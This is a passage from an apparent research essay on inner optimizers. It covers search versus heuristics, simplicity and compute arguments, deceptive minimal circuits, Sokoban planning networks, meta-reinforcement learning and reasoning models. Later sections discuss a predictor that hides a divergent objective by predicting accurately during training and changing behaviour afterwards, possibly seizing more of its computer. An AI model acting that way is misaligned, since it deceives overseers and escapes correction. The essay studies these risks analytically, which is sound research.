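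These results don't settle the disagreement, because Leela's network learned to play by predicting how often a tree search would examine each move. The searches that produced its training data had therefore already done much of the optimizing. The network may also do some searching itself. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) confirmed that the network represents future moves internally and that these representations affect which move it chooses.

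Unfamiliar positions are a better test of tuned responses. Chess960 is a chess variant that shuffles the starting positions of the back-row pieces. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes a searchless network that plays standard chess at a rating of about 2,750 but drops closer to amateur level in Chess960. We would expect this drop if the network's strength came largely from tuning to familiar positions. A program with a tree search could still look ahead from unfamiliar positions, although its heuristics might be less reliable there.

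Another commenter invented a game in which heuristics seem useless. In the one-player version, the player starts with a random string and adds A or B to it on each of ten turns. After each turn, the game scrambles the string with SHA-256, a standard function whose output is unpredictable in practice. The player wins if the final output begins with a 1. A player who chooses without calculating wins half the time. Working out every possible ending from the last turn raises the win rate to 75%, from the last two turns to 94%, and from the last three to 99.6%. The commenter who had defended heuristics then limited the claim to "realistic" tasks, but admitted not knowing how to define them.

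Many tasks call for a changing mixture of search and heuristics. One participant described watching their child solve logic puzzles. At first the child needed a lot of trial and error, but with practice she began to recognize solutions, sometimes immediately. When the puzzles got harder or she met a new kind, she went back to trial and error.

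## Simplicity, computing cost and reachability: what selection rewards in practice

Hubinger and colleagues give a second argument for why training might produce inner optimizers, which applies even if training contains only one task. Suppose a network receives the plan of a huge maze and has to output a route through it. If the route passes 10,000 junctions, with a left or right turn at each, storing it takes 10,000 bits. A program that can find a route through any maze might take only 2,000 bits, since it reads the layout from the plan. A training process biased towards short programs would therefore favour the general maze solver, even with only one maze to train on.

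On this view, an inner optimizer is a compressed version of the policy it ends up following. It also needs less built-in knowledge if it can work out at runtime which features of its surroundings matter. But a policy can be compressed only if it has a pattern. A classifier trained on random labels gains nothing from compression, because no rule is shorter than the list of labels.

The argument assumes that training prefers short programs, and Hubinger and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. Developers often penalize large weights or design networks that use the same weights in several places. Networks also tend to fit simple functions to their data even without such a penalty. And a network of limited size can do well on a complicated task only if its weights encode a compact solution.

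### The cost of running a search

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022) questions whether this is the right kind of simplicity. The usual measure of how simple a program is, Kolmogorov complexity, is roughly its length in some standard programming language. It ignores how long the program takes to run. Vendrov's extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until the order happens to be right. We can compare it with two other ways to sort ten cards:

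| Program | Length | Work needed |
|---|---|---|
| Bogosort | Very short | About 3.6 million shuffles on average |
| Insertion sort | Slightly longer | At most 45 comparisons |
| Lookup table | About 3.6 million entries | One lookup |

Bogosort is a search because it proposes complete orderings and tests them. Insertion sort puts each card into its place among those already sorted and never tests a complete ordering. A selection process picks bogosort if it penalizes only length, and the lookup table if it penalizes only running time. If it sets tight limits on both, only insertion sort meets them.

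Vendrov thinks gradient descent works under fixed limits on computation and memory. He imagines a network that can perform 50 steps in sequence, with 100 million multiplications and additions in each and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. The network has this budget for every input, and leaving some of it unused doesn't improve the score. A search uses up computation that could have gone into better heuristics. Human programmers, by contrast, write short programs, which often search, because their own time costs far more than the computer's. Vendrov suspects that this habit leads people to expect search in trained networks as well.

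He says the objection applies only to search, so gradient descent might still favour controllers, including ones that represent a target and act to reduce their distance from it. He also considers the objection weaker for tasks with few regularities to exploit. In randomly generated mazes, for example, there may be no heuristics good enough to compete with search, and even a slight preference for simplicity could then favour search. His objection therefore doesn't rule out the maze solver, but the maze solver may not be typical of what networks learn.

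Vendrov also warns that a short program can be hard to predict. In the "3n + 1" procedure, you repeatedly halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd. Starting from 26, it takes 10 steps to reach 1, but starting from 27, it takes 111 steps and climbs as high as 9,232. A large network full of heuristics may be harder to read than a short search program, but its behaviour in new situations could be easier to foresee.

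### Replies about search and simplicity

One commenter expected training to produce a mixture in which many heuristics guide an efficient search. Vendrov agreed that search is a matter of degree. But he would not call a network very search-like if it took five steps of gradient descent in a billion-dimensional space and then acted, because whatever supplied the starting point and the error signal would have done nearly all the optimizing.

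Wentworth thought Vendrov's idea of search was too narrow, and defined a search method as one that takes any problem from a broad class and returns a good solution. Wentworth argued that testing candidates one by one is the least efficient way to do this, and that people solving hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems, abstractions and analogies. Vendrov replied that this definition would include Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves systems of linear equations without testing candidate answers.

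Part of this disagreement is about what a word means, but the meaning affects what the objection can establish. Limited computation is a good reason to doubt that a network tests thousands of candidates, but a much weaker reason to doubt that it has learned a general problem-solving method, since such a method may need little computation and could replace many separate heuristics.

Another commenter defended the link between training and simplicity without assuming that gradient descent measures description length. A network with ten weights, each either on or off, has 1,024 possible settings. A behaviour that requires particular values for only four weights appears in 64 of those settings, while one that requires particular values for all ten appears in only one. Training starts from random weights and selects for behaviour, so it is more likely to end up with a behaviour that many settings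 produce. If more settings produce behaviours with short descriptions, training will tend to find those behaviours.

Vendrov answered that the commenter's argument fails for some models. If a model only multiplies its inputs by a square matrix, almost every random matrix produces slightly different behaviour, and the shortest description of that behaviour is generally the matrix itself. The commenter acknowledged that the argument works only if many parameter settings produce nearly the same behaviour.

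Vendrov believes that gradient descent favours small weights instead of short descriptions. Small weights don't always have short descriptions. A hundred arbitrary weights of about 0.1 take a hundred numbers to describe, but their squares add up to only about 1, while a single weight of 10 takes one number to describe and has a square of 100. Small weights can still go with general methods. A stronger penalty on large weights made the small predictors of Raventós and colleagues switch to regression at a smaller number of training tasks, although regression isn't a search.

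### Whether the smallest circuit can contain an inner optimizer

If short programs tend to be searches, developers might try to avoid inner optimizers by penalizing computation rather than program length. In *Open question* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether this would work in an idealized case where we select an algorithm because its past predictions were good. The algorithm might have its own goals and predict well only because it has worked out that good predictors are selected. In other circumstances, it might give false predictions that serve those goals.

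Christiano was fairly convinced that this is a real problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that considers every possible program, favours short ones and sets no limit on how long they run. So he didn't think a predictive outer objective was enough to prevent inner optimizers. But he suspected the problem would disappear if we selected only for computational efficiency.

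To make this precise, Christiano asked about the smallest Boolean circuit that solves a problem. A Boolean circuit is a set of logic gates wired together without loops, and its size is the number of gates. A predictor that pursues some other goal needs gates to work out that predicting well serves that goal. A circuit that just predicts well would be smaller because it wouldn't need those gates, and it could never conclude that it should predict badly. He couldn't prove this, because the gates that reason about the goal might be so mixed up with the rest, as in deliberately scrambled code, that no efficient procedure could separate them.

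This intuition concerns reasoning about whether to cooperate, so it doesn't obviously rule out a search that serves the task. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured more broadly that neither the smallest circuit for a problem nor the one with the fewest layers of gates can be an inner optimizer, although they called this speculative.

Hubinger argued against relying on small circuits in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019). If a circuit has to handle enough tasks that each provide some labelled images and a new image to classify, the smallest such circuit may have to train a model on the labelled images and then run it, which would make the circuit an inner optimizer. We selected the circuit for its size, but the models it finds aren't selected in the same way, because the fastest way to search for a model needn't produce the fastest model. One of those models could be deceptive, and the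 circuit would then behave deceptively on that task.

The argument assumes that learning is the most efficient way to solve some set of tasks and that the learning goes wrong on at least one of them. Hubinger found both assumptions plausible but did not prove them. A commenter pointed out that the formal proof uses no facts about deception, so it applies equally to any other property the circuit might show on one of the tasks.

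Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposed a counterexample in which the circuit's only job is to predict. We play a series of games against an opponent and train a circuit to predict its moves so that we can respond to them. The opponent knows that later games will be different. During training, it searches for and plays a strategy whose best response is as easy as possible to exploit. The smallest circuit that predicts its moves contains the same search. We win the training games, but the opponent exploits what we have learned in the later ones.

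But in a very simple game, the circuit wouldn't need the search. Suppose the game is rock-paper-scissors, and the opponent plays rock throughout training to teach us to play paper. The smallest circuit just outputs "rock", however elaborate the opponent's reasons. Kosoy's example works only when repeating the opponent's search takes fewer gates than storing its results.

A commenter on *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* raised the same objection to Hubinger's example, asking why the smallest circuit wouldn't have the best policy built in. Hubinger expected that it would when there were few problems. But each new problem adds entries to a lookup table, so with enough problems a general method needs a smaller circuit than the table does, as with the combination locks.

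Hubinger's example was finding the lowest point of any convex function, meaning one shaped like a bowl. There are far too many such functions for a table, and he thought it would be hard to do better than gradient descent. The commenter accepted that a table fails when the inputs are unlimited, but still expected a combination of very good heuristics to beat learning. On this view, people use machine learning because they don't know enough to write the heuristics themselves, but the smallest circuit isn't limited by what people know. This view holds up in some cases, such as when the functions are all parabolas of the form ax² + bx + c. The lowest point is then at x = −b/(2a), so the circuit needs neither a table nor a search.

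### Getting there by small improvements

These arguments compare finished systems, but gradient descent also has to reach a system from random weights, through versions that mostly improve. Hubinger and colleagues use the term *reachability* for how hard it is for a training process to find a particular system. They worry that a search algorithm might need many of its parts in place before it improves the score at all. A route planner, for example, has to generate routes, predict where they lead and compare them. If the first two abilities are useless without the third, training doesn't reward them. Whether training finds an inner optimizer may therefore depend on how well it can develop such parts before they improve the score.

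Hinton and Nowlan (1987), in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution*, simulated a gap of this kind and showed how trial and error within an organism's lifetime can help selection cross it. Each organism has a neural network with 20 possible connections, each with its own gene. The gene can make the connection correct, make it incorrect or leave it to learning. The network is useful only if all 20 connections are correct. If no connection is left to learning, there are 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible combinations, and having 19 correct connections is no better than having none.

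Learning in the simulation is just guessing. In each trial, an organism sets all its "?" connections at random, and it stops if the whole network is correct. Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, gives the settings: a population of 1,000, up to 1,000 trials per organism, and starting genes that are 25% correct, 25% incorrect and 50% "?". An organism that succeeds on trial i has a fitness of:

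F = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − i)/1,000

An organism that succeeds on trial 100 has a fitness of 18.1, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents. Their offspring inherit their genes but nothing they have learned.

Any incorrect gene makes success impossible. At the start, each gene has a 75% chance of not being incorrect, so only about three organisms in 1,000 have any chance. Harvey calculated the expected fitness of organisms without incorrect genes:

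| Connections left to learning | Chance of success per trial | Expected fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Already correct | 20.0 |
| 5 | 1 in 32 | 19.4 |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 15 | 1 in 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 | 1.0 |

Without learning, fitness is 20 for the one correct combination and 1 for every other. With learning, fitness rises gradually as correct genes replace "?" genes, so selection can favor partial progress toward the correct combination. Hinton and Nowlan compare this to searching for a needle in a haystack while someone tells you when you are getting close.

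In their simulation, evolution without learning never solved the problem. *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024) reports that with learning, incorrect genes had disappeared by about generation 20. By then about 20,000 organisms had lived, far fewer than the million or so possible gene combinations. Learning also helped the solution to spread. When a perfectly adapted organism mates with a different one, their offspring usually don't inherit the complete set of correct genes. Without learning, a perfectly adapted organism has on average fewer than one perfectly adapted offspring, so the solution dies out even if evolution finds it.

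### How far the genes replace the guessing

Selection does little to replace the last few "?" genes, because an organism with one has an expected fitness of 19.96, against 20 for an organism with none. In the original simulation, about 45% of genes remained "?". Harvey could not reproduce a figure this high, and his 20 runs ended with between 6% and 20% after 500 generations. He found that the first successful organism was typically the source of half or more of the gene pool within ten generations of appearing. Its "?" genes spread along with its correct ones, and some then became universal by chance.

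Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, object that Hinton and Nowlan's original runs showed only that selection favours the ability to learn. The Baldwin effect, which Hinton and Nowlan wanted to demonstrate, also requires genes to encode what organisms once had to learn. When Fontanari and Santos continued the simulation until every organism was identical, the fully correct set of genes took over in 16.7% of runs, after an average of 2,026 generations. They estimated that the chance of this without learning was about 9 in 100 million.

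They also found that giving organisms more learning trials can make the genetic solution less likely to take over. With 1,000 trials, organisms with a few "?" genes do almost as well as those with none. For 20 genes, the genetic solution is most likely to take over if organisms get only about 250 trials. In the runs where it does, no "?" genes are left, so a researcher who examined only the final population would see no sign of the guessing that made the solution reachable.

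By the 2019 definition, these organisms arguably perform a crude search, since they try options and stop when one meets a built-in test. Their outer objective is reproductive success, not prediction. But Hinton and Nowlan wrote both the guessing routine and the test themselves, and they note that the ability to recognize success must exist before learning can help. Evolution only determined how many connections to leave to the routine. Selection first relied on the inner search and then partly replaced it, but the simulation doesn't show that selection could have built the search.

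Selection needs a slope, meaning credit for partial solutions, and sources other than inner search can provide it. Houghton replaced learning with cooperation in a simulation where 1,024 agents form random groups of four. A group succeeds if, for each of the 20 properties, at least one member has the correct gene. The average agent starts with six correct genes, and this number rises quickly to 16, then more slowly to nearly 20.

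Log loss often rewards partial progress. A language model that raises the probability of the right word from 0.001 to 0.002 lowers its loss on that word by 0.69 nats, even though it would still almost never choose it. A reward given only for complete success would barely change. Training for prediction may therefore make some inner optimizers easier to reach. But log loss also rewards partial progress in rules of thumb, which may improve first and leave little for a learned search to add.

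### Evolution and gradient descent as selectors

Evolution relies on inner trial and error for a reason that mostly doesn't apply to gradient descent. Hinton and Nowlan point out that even if organisms could pass on what they learned, they would face the severe computational problem of working backwards from a trained brain, through the whole process of development, to the genes that would produce it. Gradient descent changes the network's weights directly, so it can build in a useful response without the network first having to find it by trial and error. It also revises a single network, so mating can't break up a good combination of weights.

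Gradient descent follows the slope from a single point, so it has no direction to follow where the loss is perfectly flat. Genetic search uses a population to sample many points at once. Hinton and Nowlan cite work in which combining genetic search with local hill-climbing often did much better than either method alone.

DNA also limits how long the description of a brain can be, in a way that ordinary training does not. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or 6 billion bits, which is too few to list the brain's roughly 100 trillion connections individually. Hubinger and colleagues call this an "information funnel". Evolution selects DNA, which specifies the brain only indirectly, and this favours compact designs such as a general-purpose learner or planner. Gradient descent sets each of GPT-3's 175 billion weights directly. The fact that evolution produced inner optimizers is therefore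 weaker evidence about gradient descent than it first appears.

Vendrov agrees but adds that future training methods might also have a funnel, for example if developers train one model across many computers with slow connections between them. Hubinger and colleagues mention systems that learn to design network architectures, because one policy would have to produce designs for many different problems. A commenter thought Vendrov overstated the importance of the funnel, since searching for ways to achieve a goal seems central to human abilities. Vendrov replied that humans owe their success over other species more to language and imitation, which let them accumulate knowledge, than to individual skill at searching. The commenter answered that search could be important even if culture sets humans apart.

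Memory can weaken Vendrov's original objection. His hypothetical network can take only 50 sequential steps, so if it traces a route one junction per step, it can't get through 200 junctions before it has to answer. A network that saves its progress can continue from where it stopped, which is why Hubinger and colleagues expect memory to favour inner optimizers.

Language models can get a similar benefit by writing out intermediate steps, but in pretraining they can't add their own steps to someone else's text. A long search is therefore easier to fit into reinforcement learning, which can reward the steps that help.

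## Inner optimizers under objectives other than prediction

Humans are inner optimizers whose outer objective wasn't prediction, but they were produced by evolution, not gradient descent. A small neural network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban is a closer example. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of its algorithm in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They presented the work at ICLR 2026 as *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, and called the network a "concrete example of a mesa-optimizer".

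### Pacing before the first push

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there and may make the level impossible to finish. The network gets 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it pushes onto a target. It loses 1 point for each box it pushes off a target and 0.1 for every step. A typical training level takes 30 steps, so the network gets 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 points for solving it.

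The network has about 1.28 million weights, roughly a hundredth as many as the smallest version of GPT-2. Its three layers run three times before each move and carry their memory over to the next move. Training was *model-free*, meaning the engineers gave the network no model of how the game works and no planning routine.

The trained agent often starts a level by walking in circles without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points for every step. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, argued that circling gives the network time to plan before it does something irreversible. When they showed it the opening position for six extra turns before letting it move, about 75% of the early circling disappeared. They also trained versions that could stand still for a smaller penalty than moving. As the penalty for standing still fell,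 the agents stood still more and circled less, but spent about the same total time on the two.

Six extra turns raised the network's success rate by 4.7%. Without those turns, on the levels it needed them to solve, the network put the first box on a target about four steps too early. We would expect this from a network that plans, but improvement with extra time doesn't show what the network is computing.

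### How the network builds a plan

The network's memory has 96 channels, each a grid with one number for every square of the board. Taufeeque and colleagues found that 59 of these channels store planned moves, and called them *path channels*. In a "box-right" channel, for example, a high number at a square means the network will push a box right from that square. Some channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones. The network can therefore plan to push one box right from a square and, later, another box down from the same square.

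The network extends its plan using kernels, small sets of weights that update each square based on the squares around it. Suppose a box is four squares to the left of a target, with nothing in between. In an idealized version, the network first marks "push right" on the box's square and on the square just before the target. The kernels then extend the first mark to the right and the second to the left until they meet. The kernels for continuing straight have larger weights than the ones for turning, so a path usually turns only when something blocks it.

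Walls add negative numbers to the path channels. The kernels that extend a path also spread these negative numbers back along it, a form of backtracking that erases the end of a failed path and lets another one grow. Where two paths conflict, the short-term channels for different directions suppress each other, so a slightly stronger path soon eliminates the other. When the researchers removed the kernels connecting two of the directions, two equally good paths both stayed active.

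They tested this account by changing the network's memory as it played:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Erase what the 59 path channels carry over from earlier steps | Success rate falls by 57.6% |
| Do the same to 37 path channels picked at random | Success rate falls by 41.3% |
| Do the same to the 37 other channels | Success rate falls by 10.5% |
| Edit the box and agent channels to favour a different move | The agent makes a different move as intended 88.1% of the time |
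| Turn negative numbers next to a fading path positive | The path stops fading in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels and 48.9% in short-term ones |

The second and third rows are the fairest comparison because they involve the same number of channels.

The researchers also used this account to improve the network. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards and could solve a simple zigzag level up to 15 × 15. On larger boards, its planned paths faded before they reached the target. Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 let it solve zigzags up to 25 × 25 without further training.

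### What the network optimizes for

To meet the 2019 definition, the network must search and must represent an objective. In their earlier study, Taufeeque and colleagues concluded with low confidence that it did not search by generating several plans and picking the one with the highest predicted value, because they could not find a stored value for each plan. But the later study found that several partial paths can exist at once, and that the strength of their activations works as a rough score. Targets raise this score, obstacles lower it, and the network selects the path with the highest one.

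This score leaves out part of the outer objective. The reward subtracts 0.1 points for every step, which favours short solutions, but the path channels don't represent length. The network usually picks short paths because the kernels finish building them first. To show this, Taufeeque and colleagues put two unfinished paths in the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares short of completion. The network picked the longer one. When the longer path had three squares to go and the shorter one had two, it picked the shorter.

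In ordinary play, the path that the network completes first is nearly always the shortest, just as every door in the training mazes was red. The difference between the two objectives is harmless here, but it shows that even a small network that does its task well can have an inner objective that differs from the outer one.

I would not say the case is completely clear-cut, however.

The network's search and its objective both consist of competing activations, with no separate list of plans and no scoring function. Some of its choices also remain unexplained. For example, moving the agent by one square or slightly changing the shape of an obstacle can change which plan the network follows. On Demski's continuum, the network belongs somewhere near heuristic search.

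The network does better on Flint's test of whether a system recovers from a disturbance. When the researchers forced a bad plan on the network and then stopped interfering, it usually formed a better plan and followed it.

The architecture probably made this algorithm easier to learn. The memory has the same layout as the board, and each kernel connects neighbouring squares, so a single kernel can extend a path anywhere on the board. Four more networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights, developed the same main features, but a network with a different layout might not.

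### Reading a plan and replacing it

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) had already found plans in another Sokoban network with this architecture. They count an agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

To look for plans, they used *linear probes*, simple classifiers that compute weighted sums of a network's internal numbers. For each square, the probes predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off. Probes that read the network's memory did far better than probes that read only the board, so the network must have worked out much of this information. The plans also became more accurate when the agent had to wait five steps before moving.

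The researchers then tried to replace the agent's plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take either a short or a long route, and 200 in which it could push a box along either kind of route. The agent normally chose the short route. To make it choose the long one, they added the probes' pattern for "never" to the squares of the short route and the pattern for the desired direction to the start of the long route. Depending on the layer they changed, the agent took the long route in 90% to 99% of the first set of levels and pushed the box along the long route in 56% to 81% of the second. When they added random patterns of similar size instead, the ranges were 28% to 34% and 4% to 32%.

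These results are strong evidence that the agent forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates those plans is weaker, consisting mainly of examples in which the agent drops a blocked route or assigns a box to a different target. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in a network with a more standard image-processing design and in a simplified Pac-Man game, which makes it less likely that planning depends on one architecture. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

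### Learning with frozen weights

Training on reward can also teach a network to learn. In *Learning to reinforcement learn*, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016) trained a network with memory on sessions of 100 pulls on two slot machines, with new, unknown odds in every session. The network received its last choice and the resulting reward as inputs after each pull. After 20,000 sessions, the researchers froze the weights and tested the network on 300 new sessions.

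The network still learned which machine was better, through changes in its memory rather than its weights. It lost less reward than two standard algorithms, Thompson sampling and UCB, but more than a strategy based on Gittins indices, which is optimal for this kind of problem. Without the reward as an input, the network did no better than chance.

In another experiment, the network had five pulls per session on eleven machines. Nine machines paid 1 and one paid 5, and the position of the 5 changed in every session. The eleventh machine paid between 0.1 and 1, and the amount showed where the 5 was. Pulling the eleventh machine first and then the best one four times earns 0.55 + 20, or 20.55, on average. Trying the other machines one by one until the 5 turns up earns an average of only 11. The network learned to pull the eleventh machine first, giving up some expected reward on that pull to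 find out where the 5 was.

An inner learner can adapt faster than weight updates allow, and Demski suggested that it might also adjust its speed to suit each situation. A further experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this suggestion. The network in effect adjusted its own learning rate, relying more on recent results when the machines' odds changed quickly during a session than when they changed slowly.

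In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) obtained similar results with up to 50 machines. Over 10 pulls on 50 machines, their network earned 6.8 on average, compared with 6.5 for the Gittins strategy, which they had to approximate. Over 500 pulls it earned 438.9, compared with 463.7 for Gittins and 249.6 for random choice.

To find out why the network fell behind in the longer sessions, they trained the same architecture to copy the Gittins strategy's choices, and it then did as well as Gittins. The network could therefore carry out a better strategy than reward training had found. Copying an expert's choices is a prediction task, so in this case prediction produced the better inner learner, although this training required an expert to copy.

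### Counting wins and losses

Shah's objection, that such a policy only uses what it observes, fits the two-machine problem well. If the odds stay fixed, the player needs to remember only four numbers, the wins and losses on each machine. Suppose machine A has paid on three of four pulls and machine B on one of two. If all odds were equally likely at the start, the estimated chances are (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 67%, for A and (1 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 50%, for B. The all-climate forecaster used the same rule for rain. The player also has to consider that another pull on B would be more informative. A Gittins index combines both considerations in one score per machine, so the player can choose a machine without comparing plans.

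In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues tested whether trained networks keep track of this kind of information. They used ten prediction tasks, where the outer objective was log loss, and four slot-machine tasks, where it was reward. For every task, they could calculate the *Bayes-optimal* strategy, which does best on average given how common each version of the task is.

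The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal strategies. To compare their internal workings, the researchers learned a translation from the optimal agent's memory (such as its counts of wins and losses) to the network's memory, and another in the opposite direction. Each system generally still gave similar outputs when run from the translated memory, which suggests that the two were doing similar computations.

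*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (2019) explains why this should happen. The average score over many sampled training tasks approximates the average over all possible tasks, and the Bayes-optimal strategy has the best average. The explanation applies equally to log loss and reward. For learned learning, these experiments support the middle claim, because similar networks learned to make nearly the best use of evidence under both kinds of objective. They do not show whether the two objectives are equally likely to produce search.

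One of Wang and colleagues' experiments seemed to involve more than counting. The agent chose between two actions. The first led to room 1 on 75% of tries and to room 2 otherwise, and the second did the reverse. Suppose the agent takes the second action, lands in room 1 and gets a reward. An agent that simply repeats rewarded actions will choose the second action again, while one that knows which room each action usually leads to will switch to the first. The network switched, although its training was model-free.

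Wang and colleagues caution that this pattern has other possible explanations, and a later study gives reason to take the caution seriously. In *From Memories to Maps*, Fang (2025) examined a transformer that had learned to adapt to new planning tasks and found that its strategies fitted neither standard model-free learning nor standard model-based planning. The transformer stored intermediate results in its memory and retrieved them when it had to decide.

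*Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) proves that, for one simplified transformer, an inner learning algorithm achieves the lowest possible training loss. The task is to estimate how much future reward each situation leads to. Temporal-difference learning, a standard method, corrects each estimate using the next reward and the next situation's estimate. Suppose the current estimate is 2, the next reward is 1, and the next situation's estimate is also 2, which is discounted by 10% to 1.8 because it lies further ahead. The current estimate should then move toward 1 + 1.8, or 2.8.

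In the transformer studied, each layer makes one round of these corrections. The proof shows that this solution is one of the best, but not that training must find it. Training did arrive at these weights in earlier experiments. The example is also a borderline case of an objective other than prediction, because estimating future reward is itself a form of prediction.

### Antibodies

Evolution has also produced a selection process that needs no brain. The immune system's B cells make antibodies, proteins that bind to parts of viruses and bacteria. As each B cell develops, it joins gene segments at random, so different cells make different antibodies. When an infection begins, the few cells whose antibodies happen to bind to the virus or bacterium start to multiply.

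Their descendants then mutate their antibody genes at about a million times the normal rate. Cells whose antibodies bind more strongly capture more of the invader's material and receive more survival signals from other immune cells, while many of the rest die. After several rounds, the surviving cells make antibodies that bind much more strongly than the original ones. If one B cell in 100,000 could bind to the invader at the start, picking out those cells amounts to log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits of optimization before any mutation.

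Hubinger and colleagues' argument about varied tasks explains why such a system would be useful. Pathogens change much faster than their hosts evolve, and humans have only about 20,000 protein-coding genes, far too few to encode a separate antibody for every possible pathogen. A general routine for finding antibodies is more practical, like the routine that tries combinations on a lock. Hinton and Nowlan wrote the trial-and-error routine in their simulation, but natural selection built the one in the immune system.

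The immune system's criterion also differs from the outer objective. Strong binding usually helps an organism survive and reproduce, but in hay fever the antibodies bind to harmless pollen, and in some autoimmune diseases they bind to the body's own tissues. The process that produces these antibodies is selection in Demski's sense and search in the territory in Wentworth's, since real cells compete to bind real molecules. It is less certain whether the process meets the 2019 definition, because the test is physical and nothing in the immune system represents "bind strongly" as a goal.

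### Search in written reasoning

Some language models use trial and error in the text they write. After pretraining, developers have such a model write out its reasoning before it answers, and reward it if the final answer is correct. Reinforcement learning then makes the kinds of text that led to correct answers more likely. The reward doesn't specify how to reason, so trying an idea, checking it and abandoning it can all become more common if they help the model answer correctly.

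Bush and colleagues compare the way their Sokoban agent revises its plans to the "aha moments" of DeepSeek-R1, when the model corrects its written reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 is a language model whose reasoning ability comes mainly from reinforcement learning. As an example of such a correction, a model looking for two whole numbers with a sum of 17 and a product of 72 might write that 7 and 10 give 70, reject them, and then find that 8 and 9 give 72.

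This is clearly a search, but less clearly an *inner* one. The network produces one token at a time, and it might not compare any options while computing a single token. If the system is only the network during that computation, the search happens outside it. But the reward in training depends on the whole process of writing, rereading and answering, and the text serves as memory, much like the Sokoban network's path channels, except that people can read it. It therefore makes more sense to treat the network and its text as one system, and to count the search as inner because the trained system carries it out when it runs.

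That holds only if the written steps affect the answer. A model could settle on 8 and 9 before it writes anything, and the rejected attempt would then only describe a search. Researchers can test this as they tested the path channels, by deleting or changing a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

Reasoning models are also a less pure example than the Sokoban network, because their pretraining text includes many passages in which people try something, notice a mistake and start again. Prediction may have taught them this pattern before reward made it more frequent.

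A search in text doesn't imply a lasting inner objective. In the number puzzle, the criterion comes from the question and changes when the question does. To find an objective that belongs to the model, researchers would have to look for a criterion that influences the model's choices across many unrelated tasks. Taufeeque and colleagues wrote in 2025 that modern AI agents appear to reason, but that it was unresolved whether they internally optimize a goal.

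## Inner optimization found in systems trained to predict

The Sokoban network had an obvious use for plans because it had to push boxes. A predictor has no such task, so if planning helps it, the reason must lie in what it predicts or in the process of predicting it.

### Why accurate prediction might require planning

Suppose a predictor has to guess the answer a mathematician will reach after two weeks of work on a hard problem. The mathematician will break the problem into parts and decide which to try first, and the predictor probably has to do something similar, though it may choose different parts. If it chooses badly, it wastes computation and gets the answer wrong, so its choices about what to compute have to be roughly as good as the mathematician's. The argument is weaker for questions a person can answer in a minute, since pattern recognition might be enough to predict those answers.

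Any predictor has to choose where to use its limited computation, but this may take only very simple planning unless it is predicting people. For example, a weather forecaster has to choose which clouds to simulate in detail. A small network could make that choice by learning which simulations had improved past forecasts and running more like them. Human-level planning seems necessary only for predicting people who plan.

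A partly accurate predictor of people could be more dangerous than a perfect one. If it is good at planning but mediocre at inferring what people want, it might continue someone's plan competently toward the wrong goal.

Some people go further and argue that a capable predictor would become a *consequentialist*, a system that considers a very wide range of actions and takes whichever best serves its objective. A general predictor makes thousands of small choices per second, such as which inputs to use, which computations to run and when to stop. Training has tuned all these choices to improve accuracy. If the system later becomes able to do something new, such as taking over more of the computer it runs on, it would naturally generalize by using that ability to improve accuracy too.

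Critics answer that training removes any departure from accurate prediction. Suppose part of a network makes today's forecast slightly worse to make later ones easier. The training data are fixed, so the later forecasts don't get easier. The only effect is a higher loss today, and gradient descent weakens whatever caused it.

Defenders of the argument reply that a sufficiently capable consequentialist would predict accurately throughout training and change its behaviour only afterwards, so gradient descent would have nothing to correct. The critics respond that before training could produce a system that always recognizes when training is over, it would produce versions that sometimes get this wrong, and their mistakes would raise the loss. They add that the same reasoning could be used to predict almost any behaviour after training, because a predictor that works perfectly in training and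 then crashes, or displays a picture of a paperclip, has the same loss as one that starts to scheme.

I think the critics are right that a fixed data set never rewards an objective that reaches beyond the current prediction.

That doesn't rule out such an objective, because inductive bias could still favour a system that has it over others with the same loss. Both sides can accept that a predictor makes tuned choices about what to compute, but they disagree about how far the objective behind those choices extends.

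### Cohen and Hutter's six rebuttals

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that the objective would not extend far. They consider imitation learners, which predict what a human would do and then do it. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitation learner that did would be imitating humans very poorly. Cohen and Hutter also rebut six arguments for the opposite view.

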